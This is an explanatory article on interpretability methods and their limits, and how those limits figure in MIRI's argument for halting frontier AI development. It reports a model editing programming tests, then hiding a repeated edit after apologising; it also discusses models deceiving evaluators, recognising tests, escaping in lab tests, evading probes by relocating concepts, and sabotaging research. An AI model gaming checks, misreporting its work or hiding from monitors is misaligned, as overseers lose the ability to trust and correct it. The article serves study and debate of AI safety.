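# Unreliable interpretability as an argument for halting frontier AI development

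## How trained models store what they learn, and the tools for reading it

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. It has become part of the political argument over a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier models (the most advanced models of their day). Supporters of a halt argue that nobody can read or verify what a trained model is aiming at, so nobody can know that a far more capable one would be safe. In 2025, leading interpretability researchers said their methods may never reliably detect deception, though most of them concluded that imperfect tools still belong in a set of overlapping checks. How much follows from these limits depends on what kind of object a trained model is and what the tools do.

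### Why a developer can see the numbers and miss the goal

A large language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text cut into short pieces called tokens, turns the tokens into lists of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how input becomes output. A frontier model has an enormous number of weights, and its developer can look up the value of any of them.

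Training sets a model's weights without anyone choosing them by hand. The weights start out more or less random. Training runs the model on some text, scores the result, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, then repeats this a vast number of times. At first the score measures how well the model predicts the next token of existing text. Later stages reward answers that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. Engineers write the scoring rule and choose the data. A company may also write down how it would like the model to behave, but that document can affect the model only through the data and the scoring.

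In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts generative models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Generative models, in a phrase he takes from his colleague Chris Olah, are "grown more than they are built". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), a group of 29 researchers, likewise write in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

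A good score also doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which worked because fingers and fish appeared together in the photographs. They also mention a small model that learned clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2). Researchers worked out only afterwards that it used Fourier transforms. Similarly, two models could score equally well on honesty even if one answers truthfully because truthfulness is a stable aim and the other because truthful answers score well whenever someone is checking.

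### Weights, activations and features

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same for every user and every question, activations differ from token to token. For one token at one layer, an activation is typically a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A developer can record all the activations too.

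Researchers first hoped that each position in the list, a "neuron", would stand for one thing. Amodei recounts that work on image models found neurons for cars and for wheels, and traced how the car neuron relied on detecting wheels underneath. In language models, however, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas, so researchers began studying patterns of activations across many neurons. A pattern that appears to stand for a concept is called a feature. Researchers usually assume that each feature is a direction, that the concept is more strongly present the further the arrow extends that way, and that the arrows for several concepts add up when those concepts are present together.

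The definition of a feature is still tentative. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote its own neuron. They used the third and admitted that it was slightly circular. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found satisfying formal definitions elusive.

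### Three concepts in two dimensions

A likely explanation for the jumbled neurons is superposition, meaning that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap.

Suppose an activation holds only two numbers and the model needs to represent three concepts, cats, bridges and music. Two directions at right angles would hold two concepts perfectly but leave no room for the third. Three directions can instead sit 120 degrees apart, with cats at (1, 0), bridges at (−0.5, 0.87) and music at (−0.5, −0.87). The model stores the concepts that are present by adding their pairs. Reading a concept back means multiplying the stored pair by that concept's pair, number by number, and adding the two products.

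| Concepts present | Stored numbers | Cat reading | Bridge reading | Music reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cats and bridges | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only cats are present, the cat reading is correct, but the other two are half a unit below zero when they should be zero. Elhage and colleagues call this leakage interference. A standard component of neural networks corrects it here by turning negative numbers into zero. When two concepts are present, both are read at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero, as if nothing were stored. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, a condition known as sparsity.

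The stored numbers are also ambiguous. Cats at strength 1 produce the pair (1, 0), but so do cats at strength 2 combined with bridges and music at strength 1 each. Someone reading the pair has to assume that few concepts are present at once and choose the simpler explanation.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned arrangements of this kind on their own when trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and when they were rarer still, it stored all five as a pentagon. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Elhage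 and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is fundamentally true of language models or only a useful way of thinking about them.

### The tools

The simplest checks are black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. One such method is reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer, which may or may not reflect what drives that answer. The tools below work on the model's internal numbers. Some belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal steps by which a model computes its output. Others only detect or describe what is inside the model, without explaining those steps.

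A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. They need labelled examples, such as activations recorded while a model produces a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones. Training finds the direction that best separates the two sets, and the probe can then turn any new activation into a single score with very little computation. It cannot find a property that nobody thought to label. It also detects only correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that an activation may carry information that the model never uses. A direction that separates lies from truths in the examples may track the topic of lying, which also comes up when a model summarises a crime novel. The blog Astral Codex Ten adds that a model may have several directions for what people consider one concept, such as cats in biology and cats as pets, and a probe built from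 one set of contexts may miss the others.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and activity in the long list. The second penalty applies the assumption from the cats and bridges example by favouring combinations with few concepts among all those that would give the same numbers. Each position in the list is a candidate feature, which people or other language models name by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The resulting dictionary of features has gaps, because the rebuilt activation never quite matches the original and no feature accounts for the difference. A different training text or a longer list yields different features. Sometimes a narrow feature covers some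 of the cases a broad one would otherwise cover, and the broad one is left representing something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Even a complete dictionary would describe the activations without explaining how the weights compute them, and in controlled tests these dictionaries have performed poorly compared with simple probes.

An attribution graph shows part of how a model produced a particular output by mapping which features influenced which others. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". To draw these graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a replacement model. They replace some of the original model's components with a sparse network, related to the sparse autoencoder, trained to imitate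 those components' outputs. For a chosen prompt, they add corrections so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. They then compute each link as the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later one. A raw graph can have millions of links, so they prune it, typically reducing the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

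The remaining graph covers a single prompt. The corrections appear in it as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. The method also holds fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between places in the text, so the graph shows what information moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but omits the key step of how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, even when their suppression determined the output. A replacement model that matches the original's output may use a different mechanism, so the researchers excite or inhibit the relevant features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's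 predictions.

Doing this deliberately is called steering. Researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and see how the output changes. The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model in which the company turned up the feature for the bridge until the model mentioned it in unrelated conversations. To obtain a direction, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, take the difference between activations on a prompt stating that the model is being tested and activations on a matched control prompt. In a closely related method called patching, researchers run a model on "the capital of France is", swap in an activation from "the capital of Italy is", and check whether "Paris" becomes "Rome". According to *Natural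 Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this kind of intervention has been the way to verify an explanation for most of the field's short history. It gives evidence that a direction affects the output, but doesn't reveal everything else the direction carries. In the two-number example, adding the bridge arrow to a stored cat unintentionally lowers the cat reading from 1 to 0.5.

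The newest tools translate activations into sentences. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model being studied. A verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor then produces an activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when this activation closely matches the original. A preliminary training stage on text summaries keeps the descriptions readable. In early experiments without it, some runs began producing garbled text while the match kept improving. A related tool, the activation oracle, is trained on activations paired with questions and known answers, so that researchers can ask it questions about new activations.

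The matching score does not require a description to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that reconstruction rewards whatever separates one activation from another, so a false detail can survive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, warns that the explanations sometimes contain invented details and advises reading them for themes. The verbalizer is itself a language model, as opaque as the one it describes. It reads a single layer at a single position, though Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since loosened this restriction in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Some of what an activation contains may also be impossible to put into words. Anthropic has nonetheless used the method on its own models before release and found suspicions of being tested that the models had not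 voiced.

### Reading, knowing, verifying and changing

People use the phrase "reading a model's mind" loosely to cover four different achievements. For example, a company might worry that the AI assistant that keeps its accounts is quietly working to avoid being replaced.

Reading a model's current thought means saying what an activation represents at a given moment on a given input. "Thought" is shorthand here and implies nothing about consciousness. Probes and verbalizers are meant to do this kind of reading. For example, a verbalizer might output "the auditor will not notice" while the assistant fills in a report. If the description is accurate, the company has learned something about one step of one task.

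Identifying a lasting goal requires knowing more about the model. For safety purposes, a goal is a stable tendency to bring about some outcome across many situations. It persists between conversations, so its basis must be in the weights, even if it appears in the activations only when something triggers it. The line about the auditor could come from such a goal, from a role that the prompt suggested, or from a partly memorized story about fraud. To tell these apart, the company would have to understand the mechanism well enough to predict what the assistant does in circumstances nobody has observed. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar standard for understanding a network, which is being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or to achieve other practical ends.

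One clear instance can show that a model has a bad goal, but showing that the goal is absent requires establishing that nothing in the weights would produce it on any input. A tool's failure to find the goal is evidence of absence only to the extent that the tool would have detected it in whatever form it took. Sharkey and colleagues write that monitoring for a single kind of behaviour may require understanding the model over a narrow range of tasks, while formal verification might require understanding it over the entire range. They add that the goal of "enumerative safety" might require listing or understanding the components of the whole model. Anyone trying to rule something out has to account for whatever a feature dictionary leaves unnamed, which is only a nuisance to someone reading a single thought.

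Changing a goal is a separate skill from identifying it. Developers routinely change models through training without understanding the change, and a developer might identify a goal exactly but have no clean way to remove it. Steering alters the activations during a run and leaves the weights as they were. To make a lasting change, a developer could add a probe's reading to the training score to penalise the unwanted concept. Astral Codex Ten explains that training then favours any weights that lower the reading, whether they remove the concept or just move it to another direction. If the three arrows of the earlier example are turned by 90 degrees, the model stores cats, bridges and music exactly as well as before, but a probe still pointed at (1, 0) now gives zero for cats and 0.87 for music.

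## The argument from unreadable goals to a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than 20 years, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made this case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

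The book's online supplement includes *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, in which they answer an objection they have heard from many people in the industry, including a handful of company leaders. The objection is that a model would have to think about deceiving its developers at least once before doing it, and the developers, who can see all its internal numbers, would notice. MIRI covers some of the same ground in an essay, *The Problem*, as did Yudkowsky in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, will kill everyone. Together these texts contain an argument with five premises:

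1. Developers grow models through training, so nobody specifies the goals a model ends up with.
2. Nobody can read those goals from the model's internals.
3. Good behaviour under observation cannot replace reading them.
4. At the present pace, the tools for reading models will not catch up with the models.
5. Even a working alarm for dangerous thoughts would not tell developers how to repair the model, and retraining the model until the alarm falls silent may teach it concealment.

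Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity needs to "back off from the challenge". Only premises 2 and 4 depend directly on how good interpretability tools are.

### Goals that nobody chose

In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares points out that when a model tries to escape during a laboratory test, its developers can't search the code for the line responsible and change it. He expects training to leave models with drives that happened to score well, and his main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat that led them to eat healthily. Once people could manufacture food, the same taste led them to Oreos and Doritos. A small gap between what training rewards and what a model pursues could likewise go unnoticed until the model is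 capable enough to create new options for itself.

Yudkowsky used the same comparison in 2022 and called evolution the only case we know about. A single case is weak evidence, especially since natural selection differs from neural network training in many ways. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team commented anonymously on his list of arguments that year, in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. One of them strongly agreed that good aims don't arise automatically, but thought that training on most scoring rules pushes a model's internal aims in the intended direction.

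The argument also depends on the claim that goals nobody chose would probably be disastrous. MIRI argues that more resources and more control help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence with almost any goal would leave no room for people. It compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. But training doesn't pick goals at random. It favours those that produce highly rated behaviour, so the number of possible bad goals is a poor guide to how likely training is to produce one. Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophically different goals are the default, though he finds the existing arguments plausible enough to justify a significant amount of work on averting that outcome. Premise 1 is therefore much better supported than the stronger claim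 that the unchosen goals will probably be lethal.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, disputes even the modest version. The reviewer argues that language models only predict the next element of a sequence, while the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans use traditional techniques that engineers design and can interpret. Engineers do write the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, but in current agents the trained model usually chooses the next step. Soares describes how an Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was prone to edit the tests for a programming task instead of writing a program that passed them. When a user objected, the model apologised, then edited the tests again and hid the change better, although nobody had written cheating into the surrounding software.

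### How much researchers can read

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, meaning that the logic behind a model's conclusions was no longer hidden. It later told the UK Parliament the same. The firm made this claim to assure them of the integrity of open-source models. The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

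Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response in another part of their supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and later published a pessimistic assessment of the field in 2025, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government.

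To show how far researchers were from solving the problem, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They say its engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if someone changed it. They think an interpretability researcher who links a number to a concept is more like a biochemist who suspects that a protein plays some part in Parkinson's disease. They estimate that all interpretability work so far has produced less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, though they say they didn't calculate the figure.

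They nonetheless admire the field. About ten years before writing the supplement, they told a large philanthropic foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to, and they would still recommend it. Part of their reasoning was that a grantmaker can tell good research from bad more easily in interpretability than in their own line of work.

One of the demonstrations they admire most is by Transluce, an independent research laboratory run by their friends and acquaintances. People online had recently noticed that language models tended to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had already recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. Its researchers asked the small model which number was bigger, got the wrong answer, and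 looked up which positions had been most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the summaries mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

Yudkowsky writes that he applauded hard when the demonstration ended, because he had never before seen anyone trace a fault in a language model's thinking and remove it. He also notes that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. He argues that knowing roughly what millions of positions relate to is different from knowing everything that even one of them means.

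Whether it is fair to say "we understand almost nothing" depends partly on what counts as understanding. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". One of the DeepMind commenters thought interpretability had come further than they expected in 2017 but was still far from explaining most of what happens inside a model. Another called Yudkowsky's version misleading because researchers may plausibly do better in future. Amodei recalls that for decades most people believed nobody could ever open the black box, so even partial success changed what seemed possible.

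Another complaint is that people in the industry exaggerate how mysterious AI models are. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that when a prompt evokes integrity and a model then behaves with integrity, the model is producing text similar to the text it received, and "we know how that part works". The article accepts that the inner workings of the connected neurons remain a real black box. Its explanation is true at a very general level, but a developer can't use it to predict what a model will do on an unfamiliar prompt that evokes several things at once. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an explanation can also be too detailed. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds needs to hear about gears, not quantum fields. Similarly, someone can know everything about the training procedure and the arithmetic and still not know why a model did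 something its developers never intended.

Writing out a large model's learned procedures by hand is too demanding a test of understanding, though some people defend the bleak verdict by pointing out that nobody could do it. A mechanic who couldn't build a car can still find out why one won't start. The Deep Blue standard is also too demanding for catching one kind of misbehaviour, which doesn't require knowing the full meaning of every number. But the halt argument concerns ruling out dangerous goals, and that does require something much closer to Deep Blue's legibility. "Almost nothing" is therefore an unfair description of what researchers have learned, but a fairly accurate one of how much of a frontier model they could certify as harmless.

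Yudkowsky and Soares also consider two ways around the problem: reading a model's chain of thought and using other models as monitors. They find the chain of thought much easier to follow than the numbers inside a model, but think a model could still have plenty of thoughts that never appear there. They argue that a monitor weak enough to trust will probably fail to understand the stronger model, and one strong enough to understand it may itself be dangerous. In 2022 Yudkowsky added that the concepts inside a model may be so alien that they wouldn't translate into human thinking even if researchers could isolate them. One DeepMind commenter agreed with this for highly intelligent systems, while another thought it likely that different minds arrive at the same natural concepts.

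### What good behaviour can show

Developers who can't read a model's goals might try to infer them from its behaviour, but Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that a system aware of its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive the people inspecting it. Soares illustrates this with a country that tests a candidate for dictator by putting him in charge of a small village for a week. A benevolent candidate would govern the village well, but so would a patient tyrant who wanted control of the real army, so the citizens would learn very little from a good week.

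Soares nevertheless treats misbehaviour, such as the edited programming tests, as evidence of unwanted drives. This is consistent with learning almost nothing from good behaviour, because misbehaviour can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a model with good aims misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests and a model with bad aims in 5 per cent. One instance of misbehaviour multiplies the odds that the aims are bad by five, while one clean test multiplies them by 95/99, a reduction of only about 4 per cent.

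Repeated clean tests provide more evidence, however. With these invented numbers, a hundred in a row would reduce the odds to about a sixtieth of what they were, as long as each test gave the model a fresh 5 per cent chance of slipping. A model with evaluation awareness, which recognises when it is being tested, could behave well in all hundred for that same reason, and the later results would then add nothing to the first. Soares says that models can already tell when they are being tested. MIRI accepts that the first models to plot against their evaluators do it badly, but warns against taking comfort from that. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for highly capable future systems, which are the ones the argument is about, and weaker for present models, whose tests still reveal real faults. The DeepMind commenters made a similar distinction. One agreed with Yudkowsky's objection for highly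 intelligent AI, and another said it depended on how much a system understands about its situation.

### Whether the tools will catch up

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to being able to handle the most important problems in AI. Nobody has defined a scale for measuring such progress, and the two ends of the range differ by a factor of a hundred. Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that, as of early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people and 0.01 per cent as much funding as the work of making AI more capable.

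If the field's progress doubled every year, it would need a little under six years to reach its goal from 1/50th of the way, and a little over twelve from 1/5,000th. MIRI is uncomfortable ruling out that AI will surpass humans in the next year or two, and would be moderately surprised if that were still two decades away. Depending on which of these figures are right, the tools could arrive in time or far too late.

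Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reason for pessimism. Each generation of models is typically much more complex than the last, so a method that explains one may explain a smaller share of the next. They also think the slow progress shows that the work is hard. Interpretability researchers can record every number in a model, while neuroscientists can't record every neuron in a brain, yet Yudkowsky and Soares believe neuroscientists still know more about their subject. They acknowledge that neuroscience is much older and far better funded, so it's hard to tell how much of interpretability's shortfall is due to difficulty and how much to neglect. The more neglect is responsible, the more a large increase in funding might speed up progress. Their guess also predates the 2026 tools that translate activations into sentences, although those tools can invent details. Premise 4 is a reasonable judgement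 about a race between two fields, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that today's interpretability tools fall short.

### What a working alarm would leave unsolved

If interpretability succeeded and a company could reliably see that its newest model was planning to deceive it, premise 2 would be false and premise 4 would no longer matter. Yudkowsky and Soares would still want AI development to stop, because the company could act on the warning only by not using the model. Reading the model's thoughts is "helpful, but it's not a solution", they write, since reading a mind is far from understanding it in detail or knowing how to change it. Their example is hallucination, the tendency of models to make up answers in a confident tone. Developers have known about it for years and have strong commercial reasons to remove it, but at the time of writing they still could not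 identify exactly which mechanisms cause it, much less remove them.

MIRI expects the dangerous parts of a superintelligence to be harder to remove, because they would be the same parts that make it useful. The persistence that lets a system finish a long project despite obstacles also makes it work around people who try to stop it. MIRI concludes there would be no dedicated "badness" circuits to monitor or switch off.

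The Transluce demonstration is a partial counterexample, since researchers used what they read inside a model to fix its answer. But the error was already visible in the model's output, the right answer was already known, and suppressing some activations while the model ran corrected its answers to one kind of question. With a hidden goal, developers would have no wrong answer to start from and no simple way to check that the repair had worked.

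Premise 5 combines two claims that need not both be true. Retraining a model until the alarm stops may teach it to hide, but a careful company could avoid that risk by never training against the alarm. It would still have no way to repair a bad model, but it could discard the model and train others until one passed. Whether that would work depends on how often training produces a model with acceptable goals. Suppose the alarm misses 1 per cent of bad models and never goes off for a good one. If half of all training runs turn out well, only about 1 per cent of the models that pass will be bad. If one run in a thousand turns out well, about ten bad models will pass for every good one. The alarm is very valuable in the first case and close to useless in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training very rarely produces good goals, whereas Shah doubts that anyone has shown bad goals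 to be the default, so they would disagree about how useful the alarm would be. MIRI adds that rejecting candidates for their dangerous thoughts can itself favour models whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect.

Premise 5 is thus independent of premise 2. Someone could believe that researchers will soon read models well and still accept that those researchers won't know how to build a safe superintelligence. Soares held roughly this combination of views earlier in his career. He told Clearer Thinking that some 10 or 12 years ago, before it was clear that deep learning would win out, it seemed people might be able to pause an AI and trace where a thought had come from. He began working on aligning AI with human intentions then because he already expected it to be hard. Poor interpretability is therefore one of several grounds for a halt in this argument. Accordingly, MIRI wants progress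 stopped until superintelligence can be made "alignable", a condition that readable models alone would not satisfy.

The DeepMind commenters mostly agreed that detecting a dangerous plan doesn't reveal how to build a safe system, but several thought Yudkowsky had understated what detection would achieve. One wrote that conclusive evidence that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would dramatically change the debate in the field, in the companies and around the world. If so, better interpretability tools could help the case for a halt by supplying the evidence that persuades governments to impose one. Another commenter hoped that developers would use interpretability during training to prevent a model with such a plan from arising.

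### From danger to a halt

The five premises show at most that nobody could know a superintelligence was safe. To argue for a halt, MIRI adds that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity and would have reason to. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't intervene aggressively. Soares relies less on a number. He argues that the burden of proof belongs to the people rushing to build machines smarter than themselves, who should have to explain why the plan isn't "nuts". A reader who agrees with him about the burden of proof needs only premises 1 to 3 to object to the next dangerous model, while one who disagrees will also want evidence that the goals are likely to be bad.

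MIRI also argues that one company's restraint would not be enough, because if a cautious developer discovered a threat and stopped, a less cautious one would carry on. MIRI therefore calls for an effective worldwide ban on superintelligence, with tight control over what is needed to build it. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch" for frontier development. Governments would identify the relevant developers, track the specialised hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how.

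This policy is newer than the premises. In 2022 Yudkowsky already held that nobody could read or verify a model's inner aims and that detecting a problem wouldn't fix it, but he also wrote in his list that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. He thought then that someone would have to align a powerful system well enough to use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. Soares told Clearer Thinking that he stopped doing technical research and began writing the book mainly because the rest of the field was moving much faster than work on alignment. The step to a halt thus reflects a judgement about politics and timing as well as a view of what interpretability can do.

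The DeepMind commenters accepted many of the same technical premises but drew different conclusions. Several were unsure whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI, and one thought cooperation among Western companies was feasible and might provide enough time. They listed implications for their own work, which included helping developers cooperate to avoid unaligned AGI and expanding their mechanistic interpretability research.

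## What interpretability researchers conceded in 2025

The argument for a halt depends partly on the claims that nobody can read a model's goals and that interpretability tools won't catch up in time. In 2025 several leaders of interpretability research said publicly how far the field had got and how far they thought it could go. How much weight their statements deserve depends on which AI systems each speaker had in mind and whether he was describing current tools or predicting future ones.

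### Amodei's admission and his deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its medium-sized models. Amodei suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts, in which case those features cover at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Sonnet.

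Amodei thought the same ignorance made the danger hard to judge. Developers could not rule out that training had taught a model to deceive people or seek power, but they also could not catch a model doing either. He said nobody had yet seen solid evidence of those tendencies in truly real-world conditions. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found thoroughly compelling and others laughably unconvincing. He sympathised with both reactions.

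Amodei was nonetheless optimistic about the tools. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. A developer would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again to see whether the change had worked. He said he would bet strongly on the field reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. Anthropic also set itself the nearer and looser goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. One of its later tools, the natural language autoencoder of 2026, sometimes invents details by the company's own account, so it falls well short of reliable detection by itself.

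Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He proposed more interpretability research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on exporting chips to China. The export controls might give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead, part of which they could spend improving interpretability before going further. But if such systems arrived in 2027 and the interpretability scan in 2030, even a two-year lead would be a year too short.

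Amodei did not propose a halt. He opened the essay by saying that people can steer AI's progress but not stop it. In a footnote, he doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address risk, because AI is worth so much money. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. In September 2026, however, he called for the industry to slow down.

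### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded to the essay in May 2025 with a post titled "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI", which he wrote in a personal capacity. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced the post by that title when Nanda appeared on the show that July.

In the post, Nanda did not expect current research paradigms to produce highly reliable methods for evaluating or monitoring the safety of superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He used "evaluating" to mean testing whether a model has misaligned thoughts, and "monitoring" to mean checking whether it is knowingly taking high-stakes actions against its developers' wishes. He suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, though he said the exact figure wasn't key to his argument. At that standard, one catastrophic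 attempt in a thousand would succeed. A method that stopped 95 per cent of attempts would let through 50 in a thousand, far more than Nanda's standard allows, but it would still be well worth having.

Nanda criticised an argument he had once believed, that developers can trust only what they read inside a model because a deceptive model can fake its outputs much more easily than its internal processing. He came to think that people who argue this way hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability would also fail. A model can undermine black-box methods by detecting a test and feigning obedience. But interpretability tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers usually have no known right answer to check their findings against and great trouble establishing that something is absent. Nanda did not expect these problems to be any easier to solve than those of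 black-box testing.

Nanda originally framed the post as a rebuttal of Amodei. He corrected it and apologised after rereading Amodei and finding no explicit claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. Amodei had written in a footnote that he didn't mean to imply it was the only tool for reducing risk. But Amodei expected reliable diagnosis of even very advanced AI within about a decade, whereas Nanda doubted that human researchers would get there without a fundamental breakthrough.

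Nanda called this forecast a very strong statement and said he was not that confident in it. He considered predicting the course of research highly questionable. He felt least able to predict what would happen if large numbers of AI systems took over the research, which he thought reasonably likely before superintelligence. Their work could amount to thousands of years of expert work.

He told 80,000 Hours that this might favour interpretability because the research needs little computing power compared with training frontier models, and because coding assistants seemed to help more with small new projects than with the huge, tangled codebases that companies use for training. But he also said that misaligned AIs doing the research might sabotage it, and that this would be harder to notice in a field like interpretability, where people have to use judgement to interpret experiments. He didn't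 know which effect would be larger, but he did not think the effort was "completely doomed".

In the post, Nanda concluded that people have three options. They can refrain from creating superintelligence, rely on less powerful automated researchers to find better safeguards, or deploy superintelligence without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". He did not choose between them, and advised doing as much as possible now to improve the odds. Supporters of a halt choose the first. Someone who accepts Nanda's forecast but opposes a halt has to defend either trusting the automated researchers or deploying superintelligence without fully reliable safeguards. Governments could also combine the first two options by forbidding superintelligence until automated researchers had found better safeguards. But a halt that froze AI at its present level might prevent this if those researchers had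 to be more capable than today's models.

### What Nanda stopped expecting

In the interview, Nanda described his change of mind as a move "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He had worked out that the small clock-arithmetic model used Fourier transforms. That success and others made him think that researchers might eventually understand everything important inside a model, although he always considered this unlikely.

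He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive by explaining so much of it that too little is left to contain any deception. He doesn't expect anything else to provide such a guarantee either, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

Nanda gave an example of how much a full explanation of a model's answer would have to include. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model looks up the fact, but the word "Jordan" alone also makes "basketball" a little more likely, as does the fact that basketball is a common answer to questions about sport. Other influences make the model reply in English. Nanda compared explaining all of this to understanding a person well enough to say that they are speaking 1 per cent faster than usual because they slept half an hour less.

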